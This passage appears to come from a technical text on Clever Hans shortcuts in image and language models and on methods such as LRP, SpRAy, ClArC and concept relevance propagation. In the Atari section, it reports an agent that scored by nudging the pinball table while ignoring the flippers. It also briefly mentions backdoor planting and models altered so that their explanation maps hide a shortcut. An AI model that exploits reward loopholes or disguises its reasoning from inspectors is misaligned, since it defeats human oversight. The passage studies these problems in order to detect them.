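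Test accuracy can't reveal such a strategy if the test data contain the same feature, and they usually do, because researchers tend to take training and test images from one collection. Suppose 20 of 100 horse pictures in a test set carry a copyright tag. One classifier finds all 20 by the tag and 60 of the others by the animal, while another finds 80 by the animal alone, so both find 80%. On new pictures without tags, the first would find only 75%, and a classifier that had learned less about horses would do much worse.

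### The tag on the horse pictures

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two models on the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC 2007. One was a Fisher vector classifier, a refined bag-of-words method. It compares small patches of the image with 256 typical patterns, separately for eight regions, including each quarter of the image. A linear support vector machine then classifies the result. The other model was a neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and then on PASCAL images.

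They extended LRP to the Fisher vector classifier with the epsilon rule and spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, so the classifier's maps are coarser than the network's. The accuracy figures below are average precision, which is high when a model ranks pictures that contain the object above those that don't.

| Class | Fisher vector | Neural network | Where the Fisher vector maps were bright |
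|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | Wool texture and grass |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water below the boat |
| Aeroplane | 79.1% | 88.1% | Sky in the upper half |
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | Copyright tag, hurdles |
| Mean of 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% | |

The accuracy gap between the two models was already a warning for sheep, but for horses it was only about one point. The network's relevance maps for horses highlighted the animal, while the classifier's highlighted the corner with the tag.

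In their 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures to test this. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared and the rest of the map stayed the same. The network's prediction hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the classifier labelled it a horse only when they pasted the tag into the corner.

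The whole test set shows the same pattern as these individual pictures. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network. The average map over the horse pictures was also brightest at the lower left.

Lapuschkin and colleagues blame the small size of the collection and the division of the image into regions, which lets the classifier learn that something in a particular quarter of the image goes with horses. The network had the advantage of training on ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses. However, neural networks can have the same problem. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) examined the same horse class with networks that represent uncertainty about their weights, and found reliance on the watermark with high certainty. In another picture, the relevance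 was on the rider.

### Agents that play Atari games

The 2019 study also covered networks that had learned by trial and error to play Atari games better than human players. These networks receive the last four frames and estimate the future reward of each possible action. Lapuschkin and colleagues explained the estimate for the chosen action.

In Video Pinball, the flippers had no relevance at any point in the game. The agent moved the ball by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. The agent first steered the ball through a passage at the top right four times, which earned an extra ball, and then moved to the top left, where it could score indefinitely.

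The nudging strategy fits the Clever Hans label less well, since the points were real and the agent broke no rule of the game. Lapuschkin and colleagues call the strategy rational. It would fail on a real pinball machine, which tilts after a few strong movements, or if an update changed the game's nudging limit. A patient observer could have noticed the nudging without relevance maps, but would have found it harder to tell that the agent ignores the flippers altogether.

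Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, gave a more favourable result. The researchers saved the network after each of 200 training stages, repeated the training six times, and measured the relevance of each object per pixel, relative to the average pixel:

$$r=\frac{\text{relevance on object}}{\text{total relevance}}\cdot\frac{\text{area of frame}}{\text{area of object}}$$

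The ball became relevant first and the paddle a little later. After about 40 stages of training, relevance began to grow at the sides of the wall, where the agent was learning to dig a tunnel and send the ball behind the bricks, as good human players do. Gradient maps did not highlight the tunnel area. After losing a ball late in a game, the trained agent sometimes did not launch the next one, and play resumed only because the set-up made it choose a random action 10% of the time.

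### Spectral relevance analysis

Someone has to look at each map, and a collection may have thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps of one class so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group. It works as follows:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink all maps to the same small size by adding up the relevance in each cell of a grid. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
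3. Link each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps. The entry $w_{ij}$ of a matrix $W$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 otherwise.
4. Count each map's links, write the counts on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and compute the eigenvalues of $L=D-W$.
5. Sort the eigenvalues and look for a sudden jump, the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups.
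6. Assign the maps to groups with a standard clustering method and inspect examples from each, starting with small groups far from the rest.

The number of eigenvalues that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Take six maps, three bright on the horse and three bright in the corner, and link each map to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. Real groups usually touch. If one link joins a horse map to a corner map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is exactly zero now, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still points to two groups. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which makes classes with different numbers of images comparable.)

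The horse class stood out most among the Fisher vector classifier's 20 classes. SpRAy separated four strategies: a horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. Clustering the photographs themselves gave a single group, as did clustering the network's relevance maps. The tag covers too few pixels to make the photographs look alike, but it dominates the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps.

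SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had filled the space above and below wide photographs by repeating the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced plain blue bands, and one group of aeroplane relevance maps was bright in those bands. To test whether the network was using them, the researchers filled the space with mirrored image content, random colours or random noise instead. All three lowered the average aeroplane score, noise the most. In pictures without aeroplanes, bands of plain sky blue raised the score. The network also recognised the aeroplanes themselves, so the bands were an additional cue.

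SpRAy can't determine which groups of maps are a problem. Before testing a suspicious feature on real images, a person has to identify what the maps in a group have in common and decide whether a classifier could legitimately use it. That decision isn't always obvious. Horses often jump over hurdles, so a system for sorting sports photographs might reasonably use hurdles to recognize horses, but a system for detecting horses on a road should not.

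### From 20 classes to 1,000

On PASCAL VOC, a researcher can compare the eigenvalues of all the classes by eye. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, added a score that ranks them. They cluster each class's maps several times with different numbers of groups. For each clustering $C$, a standard statistical method, Fisher discriminant analysis, gives a value $R(C)$, which is high if the groups are compact and far apart. The class score is the average over the set $\mathbb K$ of clusterings:

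$$\tau=\frac{1}{|\mathbb K|}\sum_{C\in\mathbb K}R(C)$$

They tested the score on handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. In each of ten experiments, they coloured 20% of the training examples of one digit and trained a network. They then coloured every test digit the same way to see whether the network had learned to rely on the colour. The score was high for six digits. For five of these, the network's accuracy fell from at least 98% on normal digits to below 30% on coloured ones. The score missed the shortcut for the digit 8, staying close to zero even though the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8.

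On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues applied the method to VGG-16 and then looked through some of the classes themselves. They found the following:

| Class | Feature shared by a group of maps |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | The same watermark |
| Carton | One watermark in Chinese characters and another in Latin script |
| Stole | The head of a shop mannequin |
| Laptop | Near-copies of one rendered laptop on a white background |
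| Mountain bike | A grey border with a watermark |
| Swimming trunks | Bare male torsos |

To check the ranking, the researchers judged by hand whether a shortcut was present in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. A high score was a strong indicator of a shortcut, but the ranking was hardly better than chance among the low-scoring and random classes. Some of the lowest-scoring classes had shortcuts too. The judgements were subjective, so this test measures agreement with what the researchers could see.

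The most distinct group is not always the faulty one. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and the faulty group, which showed torsos, came third. The groups in this class separated best when Anders and colleagues clustered relevance at an intermediate layer instead of at the pixels. This makes sense for a feature that varies in position and size, since comparing pixel by pixel matches only things in the same position.

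Searching for unusual activations without computing relevance works less well. Anders and colleagues put a small patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, and applied a method designed to detect backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a pattern to pictures of other classes and changing their labels. The method detected backdoors perfectly but did no better than guessing on the aeroplane patch. A backdoored picture stands out because the pattern is the only evidence for its label, whereas a Clever Hans picture also contains the real object.

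### X-rays and foundation models

Many systems now build on foundation models, large models that learn general representations, typically from data without task labels. A shortcut in a foundation model can affect every system built on it, while a shortcut in one classifier affects only one task. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for shortcuts in foundation models.

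A foundation model turns an image into a list of numbers, and there is no class score to explain. Kauffmann and colleagues explained the similarity of two images instead, which is the sum of the products of their numbers. Their method, BiLRP, runs LRP from each number in both images and multiplies the resulting scores:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

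Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number for image $x$, and the symbol $\otimes$ pairs every part of one image with every part of the other. Suppose each X-ray has a single number. The first X-ray's number is 3, with 2 from a printed label and 1 from the lungs, and the second's is 4, with 3 from a label and 1 from the lungs. Their similarity is $3 \times 4 = 12$, of which the pair of labels accounts for $2 \times 3 = 6$ and the lungs in the two images for only $1 \times 1 = 1$.

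In the X-ray case, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. They combined X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with a smaller public collection on GitHub that included images with and without the disease. The balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 88.6%. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP rated COVID-19 images as similar because of text printed on them. On the GitHub images alone, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the healthy cases, a rough figure because there were only 25 of them.

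Kauffmann and colleagues argue that such shortcuts come less from the data than from the way the foundation models learn. The X-ray case supports this only weakly, because all of the COVID-19 images in the training set came from GitHub and 94% of the others came from NIH, so any trace of the source would have helped a classifier. The experiments with ordinary photographs are better evidence, because several models were compared on the same data. The researchers trained simple classifiers on three foundation models to tell apart eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. They then tested the classifiers on truck pictures with a logo added to each one, and on fish pictures that also show people.

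| Model | Trucks | With logo | Fish | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP learns by matching images to captions, which rewards reading any text in the picture, and it was the only model whose performance the logo hurt much. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph. A person in the centre appears in most crops, and BiLRP showed that these models responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. Part of the drop on the fish pictures probably has another cause, since the network trained with labels also fell two points.

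### Shortcuts that a map doesn't show

The copyright tag was an easy case, because it was small, always in a similar place, and readable. Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a shortcut without these properties. Their detector for faulty factory products, which they call D2Neighbors, compares a photograph pixel by pixel with pictures of faultless products and reports a defect if the distance is large. For five of the fifteen products in a standard collection it did very well, with an average F1 score of 0.92. (F1 is a measure that falls with both false alarms and missed defects, and its maximum is 1.)

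Ordinary relevance maps looked reassuring because they placed most of the relevance on the defect and only a faint haze over the background. The researchers then inserted a virtual layer that converts the image into patterns of different fineness and back again. This leaves the output unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to each level of fineness. The haze came mostly from the finest patterns, which had nothing to do with defects.

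They then shrank the photographs with a better method that smooths away the finest detail. The detector's F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. A user looking only at the pixel maps would have had little reason to expect this, and the virtual layer helps only if someone already suspects that fine detail is the problem.

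Other shortcuts appear on the map, but the person looking does not recognise them. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the network's maps for all 20 PASCAL classes by hand and missed the blue bands on the aeroplane pictures until SpRAy grouped the maps. This is one team's experience and not a controlled study of how well people read maps, but the team included inventors of LRP, so other users are unlikely to do much better. Subject experts may also be needed, because Anders and colleagues note that telling a shortcut from a valid sign often requires knowledge of the field. This matters for the skin-lesion images that they also analysed.

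SpRAy can miss a shortcut too, because it looks for differences between maps of the same class. If every horse picture had carried the tag in the same corner, all the maps would have formed one group. A developer can also hide a shortcut on purpose. Anders and colleagues cite research in which people altered a model so that its maps became arbitrary while its predictions stayed the same.

### Language models

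Language systems also take shortcuts, and researchers found some of them without relevance maps. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* describes tests in which a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A classifier that never saw the first sentence did significantly better than always guessing the most common answer. In a test where models answer questions within a conversation, cues in the earlier turns were enough to guess the right answer up to 84% of the time. Leaving out part of the input is a simple and convincing check, but researchers must first suspect that the model can do without that part.

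There is less evidence from relevance methods on current language models. Allouche and Keshet's method corrects a known shortcut, in which models rely too much on the text when they describe an image, but it does not search for new ones. Kauffmann and colleagues propose extending their analysis to the representations in large language models, but they tested it only on images.

SpRAy does not work directly on text. It compares maps cell by cell, but the same suspicious phrase may start at the third word of one text and the fortieth of another. Clustering the relevance of internal neurons, as Anders and colleagues did for swimming trunks, would avoid this problem, but the person inspecting a cluster would then have to work out what those neurons respond to.

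## Removing a spurious concept from a trained model

The simplest remedy for a classifier that relies on a copyright tag is to delete the tagged pictures and retrain it, but this loses useful pictures of horses, and retraining a large model takes a lot of computation. Anders and colleagues instead proposed class artifact compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that correct the trained model by removing the influence of one spurious concept, which they call an artifact.

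### The procedure

1. Collect images of one class with the artifact and without it. The groups that SpRAy finds can supply these labels.
2. Pick a hidden layer and record its activations for both sets.
3. Estimate the direction $v$, a vector of length 1, in which the activations shift when the artifact is present. Kim and colleagues introduced such directions in 2018 as concept activation vectors.
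4. Correct the model along $v$, either by projection or by further training.
5. Insert the artifact into other images and check that the predictions no longer follow it.

The projective version, P-ClArC, adds one operation to the network after the chosen layer and needs no retraining. It replaces each activation vector $a$ with

$$h(a)=a-v\,v^\top(a-z)$$

where $z$ is the mean activation of the clean examples. The product $v^\top(a-z)$ measures how far the activation exceeds the clean mean along $v$, and the formula subtracts that excess.

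Suppose the layer has two neurons, the activation is (3, 4) and the direction $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). The activation's component along $v$ is $0.6\cdot3+0.8\cdot4=5$. If the clean mean has a component of 1, the excess is 4, and subtracting $4\cdot(0.6,0.8)=(2.4,3.2)$ leaves (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 2.5) also has a component of 5 along $v$ and becomes (2.6, −0.7). The part of each activation at right angles to $v$ stays the same.

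The augmentative version, A-ClArC, uses the same formula with the mean of the artifact examples as $z$. If that mean has a component of 5 along $v$, a clean activation of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (3, 4), as if the image had a tag. A-ClArC does this to a random share of the images from all classes while training continues. The tag then no longer indicates a class, so training pushes the layers above to rely on other evidence. The layers below stay frozen so that $v$ keeps its meaning.

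Anders and colleagues describe projection as suppression, not unlearning, because the model gets no chance to learn a replacement for the removed concept. If a classifier had learned little about horses apart from the tag, projection will not add to that.

Projection also assumes that every other concept is orthogonal to $v$, so that clean images hardly vary along it. If a clean image has an activation of (1, 3), which measures 3 along $v$ for some unrelated reason, the formula changes that activation to (−0.2, 1.4) although there was nothing to remove. Most later methods are designed to limit this damage.

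### The first experiments

Anders and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet classes for ten epochs with A-ClArC and compared it with a copy fine-tuned normally. They then pasted an artifact into every validation image. With the cutting pattern from jigsaw pictures, the normal copy's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected model kept about 50%. Pasting in the watermark from garbage truck pictures barely affected either model, so a watermark can stand out in relevance maps and still have little effect on accuracy.

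The best layer for removing an artifact depended on the artifact. Simple patterns in a fixed position were easiest to remove near the input, while a shop mannequin's head, which varies in position and pose, was easiest to remove deep in the network.

In the ISIC 2019 collection of skin-lesion images, coloured band-aids appear only beside harmless moles, so a model may take a band-aid as a sign that a lesion is benign. Anders and colleagues added the band-aid direction to the activations of a deep layer for every image, and the average probability of the true class fell from 0.97 to 0.11. Projection restored it to 0.96, but this recovery was almost guaranteed because projection removes the same direction that they had added. They therefore also computed relevance maps for the direction itself, and at this layer the maps picked out the band-aids.

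The results were poorer on Adience, a collection of face photographs, where a gender classifier used shirt collars as a sign of a man. Anders and colleagues estimated the collar direction from pictures of men only, since few women in the collection wear collars. The direction also responded to uncovered ears, and in one picture the correction removed a pearl necklace. Projection at the deepest layer tested corrected 8.4% of the errors on men and 3.1% of those on women, but it also turned 0.4% and 0.9% of the correct answers, respectively, into errors. Overall accuracy fell because the model had already been right 94% of the time.

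### Why the direction matters

Anders and colleagues took $v$ from the weights of a linear support vector machine that separates images with the artifact from images without it. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) showed that such weights can point in the wrong direction, because a classifier also uses suppressor variables.

Suppose the artifact raises the first of two neurons by 1, while image brightness adds the same random amount to both. The classifier's direction is then (0.71, −0.71), but the artifact moves activations along (1, 0). If the clean mean is zero, removing the component of the activation (1, 0) along the classifier's direction gives (0.5, 0.5). Half of the artifact's effect on the first neuron remains, and the second neuron, which the artifact did not affect, has changed from 0 to 0.5. Removing the component along (1, 0) instead gives (0, 0).

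Pahde and colleagues instead estimate the pattern that the artifact leaves in the activations, using the same covariance formula as PatternAttribution. With only two labels, artifact or no artifact, this pattern is the direction from the mean activation of clean images to the mean activation of images with the artifact, and computing it requires no tuning. The classifier's weights are still better for deciding whether an image contains the artifact.

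Researchers compare the two estimates by inserting an artifact into images and recording how the activations change. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) reports that in VGG-16 the pattern had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change (1 means the same direction), compared with less than 0.6 for several kinds of classifier.

A better direction did not always produce a better model. Pahde and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on images of skin lesions, with a timestamp added to some of the melanoma images, then corrected the model with the gradient penalty described below. When every test image had a timestamp, the correction raised accuracy from 54% to 73% using the pattern and to 59% using the support vector machine. On clean images, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 76% using the pattern and to 82% using the support vector machine.

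### Penalising sensitivity to the artifact

Dreyer and colleagues add a term to the training loss that punishes the model for reacting to the artifact:

$$L_{RR}=\big(\nabla_a f\cdot v\big)^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_a f$ measures how the output responds to each neuron in the chosen layer. If it is (2, 1) and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), the output changes by 2 for each unit of movement along $v$, and the penalty is 4. A gradient of (2, −1.5) would make the penalty zero, though the output would still depend on both neurons. The method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), leaves the activations unchanged and changes how the upper layers use them.

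They compared it with both original versions and with Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), an older method that penalises the gradient inside an image region marked as irrelevant. Three of the four artifacts were planted: a text message hidden in the least significant pixel bits of skin-lesion images, extra brightness in hand X-rays used to estimate a child's bone age, and a timestamp in ImageNet photographs. The fourth occurs naturally in a collection of celebrity portraits, where people with collars are rarely blonde and models use this to predict hair colour. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy in percent on clean images and on images with the artifact.

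| Correction | Skin lesions | Bone age | ImageNet | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 / 56.8 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 96.8 / 58.3 |
| RRR | 78.7 / 61.1 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 95.5 / 74.7 |
| P-ClArC | 60.8 / 59.9 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 96.5 / 64.4 |
| A-ClArC | 77.1 / 65.0 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 96.1 / 62.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.5 / 71.2 | 71.1 / 74.2 | 66.5 / 64.0 | 95.8 / 75.3 |

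RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the artifact in all four columns, and also with VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0. Dreyer and colleagues say that it did not significantly hurt accuracy on clean images, but this understates the loss, since ResNet-18 lost four percentage points on the X-rays and three on the skin lesions. RRR did little for the brighter X-rays, where there is no region to mark. Projection was unpredictable, and with EfficientNet-B0 it reduced accuracy on clean skin-lesion images from 84.2% to 19.7%.

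The penalty can also apply to a single class. Dreyer and colleagues added the timestamps mainly to pictures of tench, a fish, but a model needs similar features to recognise digital clocks. Both older ClArC versions lowered accuracy on clocks and related classes, while a penalty on the tench output alone did not. The method made training VGG-16 about 20% slower, compared with 73% for RRR.

### Correcting only when the artifact is present

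Projection changes the activations of every image, including the many without the artifact. In *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024), the network first processes each image normally. The upper layers run again on the projected activations only if the network predicts a class linked to the artifact, a detector finds the artifact, or both.

They tested this on ISIC 2019, where they linked band-aids, skin markers and light reflections to particular diagnoses. Correcting several artifacts at once means removing all their directions together. The table shows percent accuracy on clean images and on a test set with a reflection added to every image.

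| Projection applied | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| Always | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| If the predicted class is linked | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| If the class is linked and the detector fires | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Projecting every time lowered performance on clean images by 16 to 34 points. Projecting only when both conditions were met lowered it by less than one point, but VGG-16 also lost most of the benefit, because the conditions did not always trigger when they should have. For VGG-16, using the predicted class as the only condition was the better compromise.

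Bareeva and colleagues also examined why projection does so much harm. Clean images of pale skin or white patches had high values along the reflection direction, and both features may matter for a diagnosis. The harm grows with the number of artifacts. In a set of computer-generated birds with ten planted background objects, removing all ten directions from VGG-16 reduced clean accuracy from 91.8% to 4.6%, which is worse than guessing among the ten classes. Conditional correction avoids this for clean images, but projection can still remove valid features from images that contain the artifact.

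### Reveal to Revise

A model rarely has just one shortcut. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) makes correction a four-step cycle: find a suspicious feature, label and locate it in the images, correct the model, and test it again.

The artifact direction $v$ also helps locate the artifact in an image. LRP starts at the hidden layer, where each neuron's relevance is its activation times its entry in $v$. In the example above, these relevances are 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to 5. Passing this relevance down to the pixels shows where the artifact is, and the researchers can then cut out a band-aid and paste it onto a clean picture for testing.

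They corrected a VGG-16 model for three skin-lesion artifacts in turn, using RRR with masks made this way. The table shows the percentage of relevance that fell on each artifact.

| Corrected so far | Skin marker | Band-aid | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4 | 45.5 | 24.2 |
| Skin marker | 13.1 | 35.0 | 21.3 |
| Skin marker, band-aid | 12.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| All three | 14.6 | 15.7 | 8.5 |

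The training images still contain the artifacts, so a model can relearn an old shortcut while it is being trained to ignore a new one. Pahde and colleagues kept the earlier penalties to prevent this, but relevance on the skin marker still rose slightly in the last round.

Accuracy changed much less than relevance. It rose by 0.6 to 3.1 points on images with the artifacts pasted in and stayed at about 80% on the original test set. When Pahde and colleagues compared methods on the band-aid alone, RRR reduced its relevance from 45.5% to 14.3% and A-ClArC only to 42.8%, but accuracy on images with a band-aid rose from 71.5% to 74.4% with RRR and to 73.1% with A-ClArC. RRR trains the model directly to ignore the marked region, so a cleaner relevance map is weak evidence of better decisions. Accuracy with the artifact inserted is a better test, though a pasted band-aid may cover part of the lesion.

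Sometimes none of the methods worked well. In one test, a line of text was planted in the images of one class, and VGG-16 correctly classified only 19.1% of the images with the text. RRR raised this to 32.4% and A-ClArC to 21.0%, while projection had no effect. Only the last layers were retrained, which was apparently not enough for the model to learn another strategy.

Labelling the images takes the most work in the cycle. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) reduce this work by ranking all images by how far their activations extend along $v$. An expert checks the top of the list and corrects the labels, and the researchers then estimate $v$ again. They applied this method to four medical datasets, including heart recordings, and to both vision transformers and convolutional networks.

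### Group labels, last-layer retraining and counterfactuals

Researchers outside the explanation field have also developed remedies for this problem. These usually divide the data into groups by class and artifact, such as horses with a tag, horses without a tag, other pictures with a tag, and other pictures without a tag. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the model to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from every group.

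*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares both with P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). CFKD generates slightly altered images that would change the model's decision and adds them to the training data to break the spurious link. Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard by using few images and a very strong link between artifact and class, including in the validation data.

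The methods based on explanations generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. Bender had proposed CFKD in 2023, so this is not an independent test of it. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to a model that was already biased, although it normally guides training from the start. This let them compare all the methods on equal terms, but it may have made Group DRO perform worse.

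All the methods except CFKD needed group labels, including both ClArC variants, so Delzer and Bender ran each of these once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. Small groups also left too few unusual examples in the validation data to choose settings reliably. For example, a user with only a handful of untagged horses cannot tell whether a stronger penalty helped. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), which uses CFKD both to find and to correct shortcuts, still describes RR-ClArC as the state of the art among earlier corrections of this kind.

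### Erasing concepts from language models

Language model researchers use similar projections for what they call concept erasure. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP; Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear classifier to detect a concept such as gender in a model's representations of text, projects out the classifier's direction, and repeats the process with a new classifier. LEACE (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) calculates in one step a change to the representations that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

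Erasure has a stricter aim than ClArC. It tries to remove all linear traces of a concept, whereas RR-ClArC only stops the output from depending on the concept and leaves it readable in the activations. Like ClArC, erasure risks removing features that the task needs. Bareeva and colleagues cite an analysis by Kumar and colleagues that shows this for INLP. They suggest applying INLP and LEACE only under certain conditions, as they did with projection, but have not tested this.

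### Entangled and unknown artifacts

Directions for concepts that often occur together tend to be similar. In the celebrity portraits, beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, so removing one direction also weakens the other. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) makes the estimated directions closer to perpendicular while still matching them to their concepts. Removing a shortcut with these directions harmed related concepts less than removing it with the usual ones. The adjustment helps only with labeled concepts, and the model may have mixed the artifact with a feature that nobody has labeled.

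None of the ClArC methods can correct an artifact that nobody has found. Bareeva and colleagues also warn that retraining a model to correct a known artifact may strengthen shortcuts for which there are no labels, because training still favors easy evidence. The hand X-rays contain a shortcut that is easy to miss. Radiologists place a small lead "L" beside the hand to mark the side. Because the images are scaled to make all hands about the same size, the letter looks larger next to a young child's hand, and models used its size to estimate age. Pahde and colleagues found no SpRAy group for this artifact and discovered it only by examining which concepts inside the network were relevant.

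## Attributing to internal concepts and neurons

A relevance map shows where in an input the evidence lies, but not what the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that tells bird species apart. Its maps highlight the head or upper body for almost every species, so a user can't tell whether the network relied on the colour of the eye, the shape of the beak or something else.

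LRP's backward pass scores every hidden neuron on its way to the pixels, so it computes most of what is needed to attribute a prediction to internal neurons and concepts. Researchers at first mostly treated these scores as a by-product.

### Concept relevance propagation

In a convolutional network, a channel consists of the outputs of one filter at all positions in the image. Achtibat and colleagues treat each channel as the detector of one concept, such as fur. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), works as follows:

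1. Start from the logit of a class and run LRP down to a chosen hidden layer.
2. Add up the relevance in each channel and rank the channels.
3. Pick one channel and set the relevance of all the others in that layer to zero.
4. Continue the pass to the pixels, which gives a map for this channel's part in the decision.
5. Collect other images in which the channel was highly relevant, so that a person can work out what it detects.

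The propagation rule changes only by a factor that is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to the chosen channel $c$ and 0 otherwise:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ added to the sum $z_j$ inside neuron $j$. The network used earlier to compare propagation rules has two hidden neurons, $h_1=x_1+x_2=3$ and $h_2=2x_1-3x_2=1$, and the output $h_1+2h_2=5$. If each hidden neuron stands for a concept, the basic rule gives these scores:

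| Relevance passes through | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $h_2$ only | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| Both | 10 | −5 | 5 |

The ordinary scores in the last row don't show that $x_2$ supported $h_1$. The scores in each restricted map add up to the relevance of its neuron, so a user can compare how much different concepts contributed.

That total can differ from the impression a map gives. In a photograph of a dog, the eye stood out on the ordinary map, but the "fur" channel had more relevance than the "eye" channel. The eye's smaller share fell on far fewer pixels, which made each of them brighter. For a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary map mainly highlighted the head, but the most relevant concept was the dotted texture of the plumage.

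Users can also restrict the pass at several layers at once, which leaves only the relevance that flows through all the chosen channels. Achtibat and colleagues used this to break a concept down into simpler ones. One VGG-16 channel seemed to detect animals on branches, and in a photograph of a bee-eater (a colourful bird) its relevance came from channels in lower layers for horizontal wood and bright feathers. The researchers named these concepts by interpreting example images.

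### Choosing examples by relevance

Researchers usually find out what a neuron detects by collecting the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which the neuron has the most relevance for a prediction, and call this relevance maximisation.

The two selections can differ because a strong activation may have no effect in later layers. Suppose two channels feed a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-3x_2)$. An image with activations of 6 and 5 gives 12 − 15 = −3, so the neuron stays off and passes no relevance to either channel. An image with activations of 3 and 1 gives 3, and if the neuron has a relevance of 3, the basic rule assigns 6 and −3 to the channels. Selecting by activation would still pick the first image.

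In one VGG-16 channel, eight of the ten classes with the strongest average activation were vehicles, and the other two were bananas and artichokes. The classes for which the channel was most relevant were alligator, limousine and crocodile. It was the second most relevant channel in its layer for an alligator picture, but ranked 27th for an ambulance picture that activated it strongly. Across VGG-16's layers, the example images chosen by activation and those chosen by relevance had less than 30% in common.

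Another channel appeared to detect thin white lines, because the images that activated it most showed spider webs and whiskers, but the images chosen by relevance mostly showed written characters. Achtibat and colleagues found this channel while examining a picture of a safe with a watermark, then found similar watermarks in classes such as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". When they switched off the 20 most relevant channels in the watermark region one after another, the network lost some confidence, but the watermark was not decisive. The network also uses the channel legitimately to recognize a puma's whiskers and spider webs, so deleting it could harm other classes.

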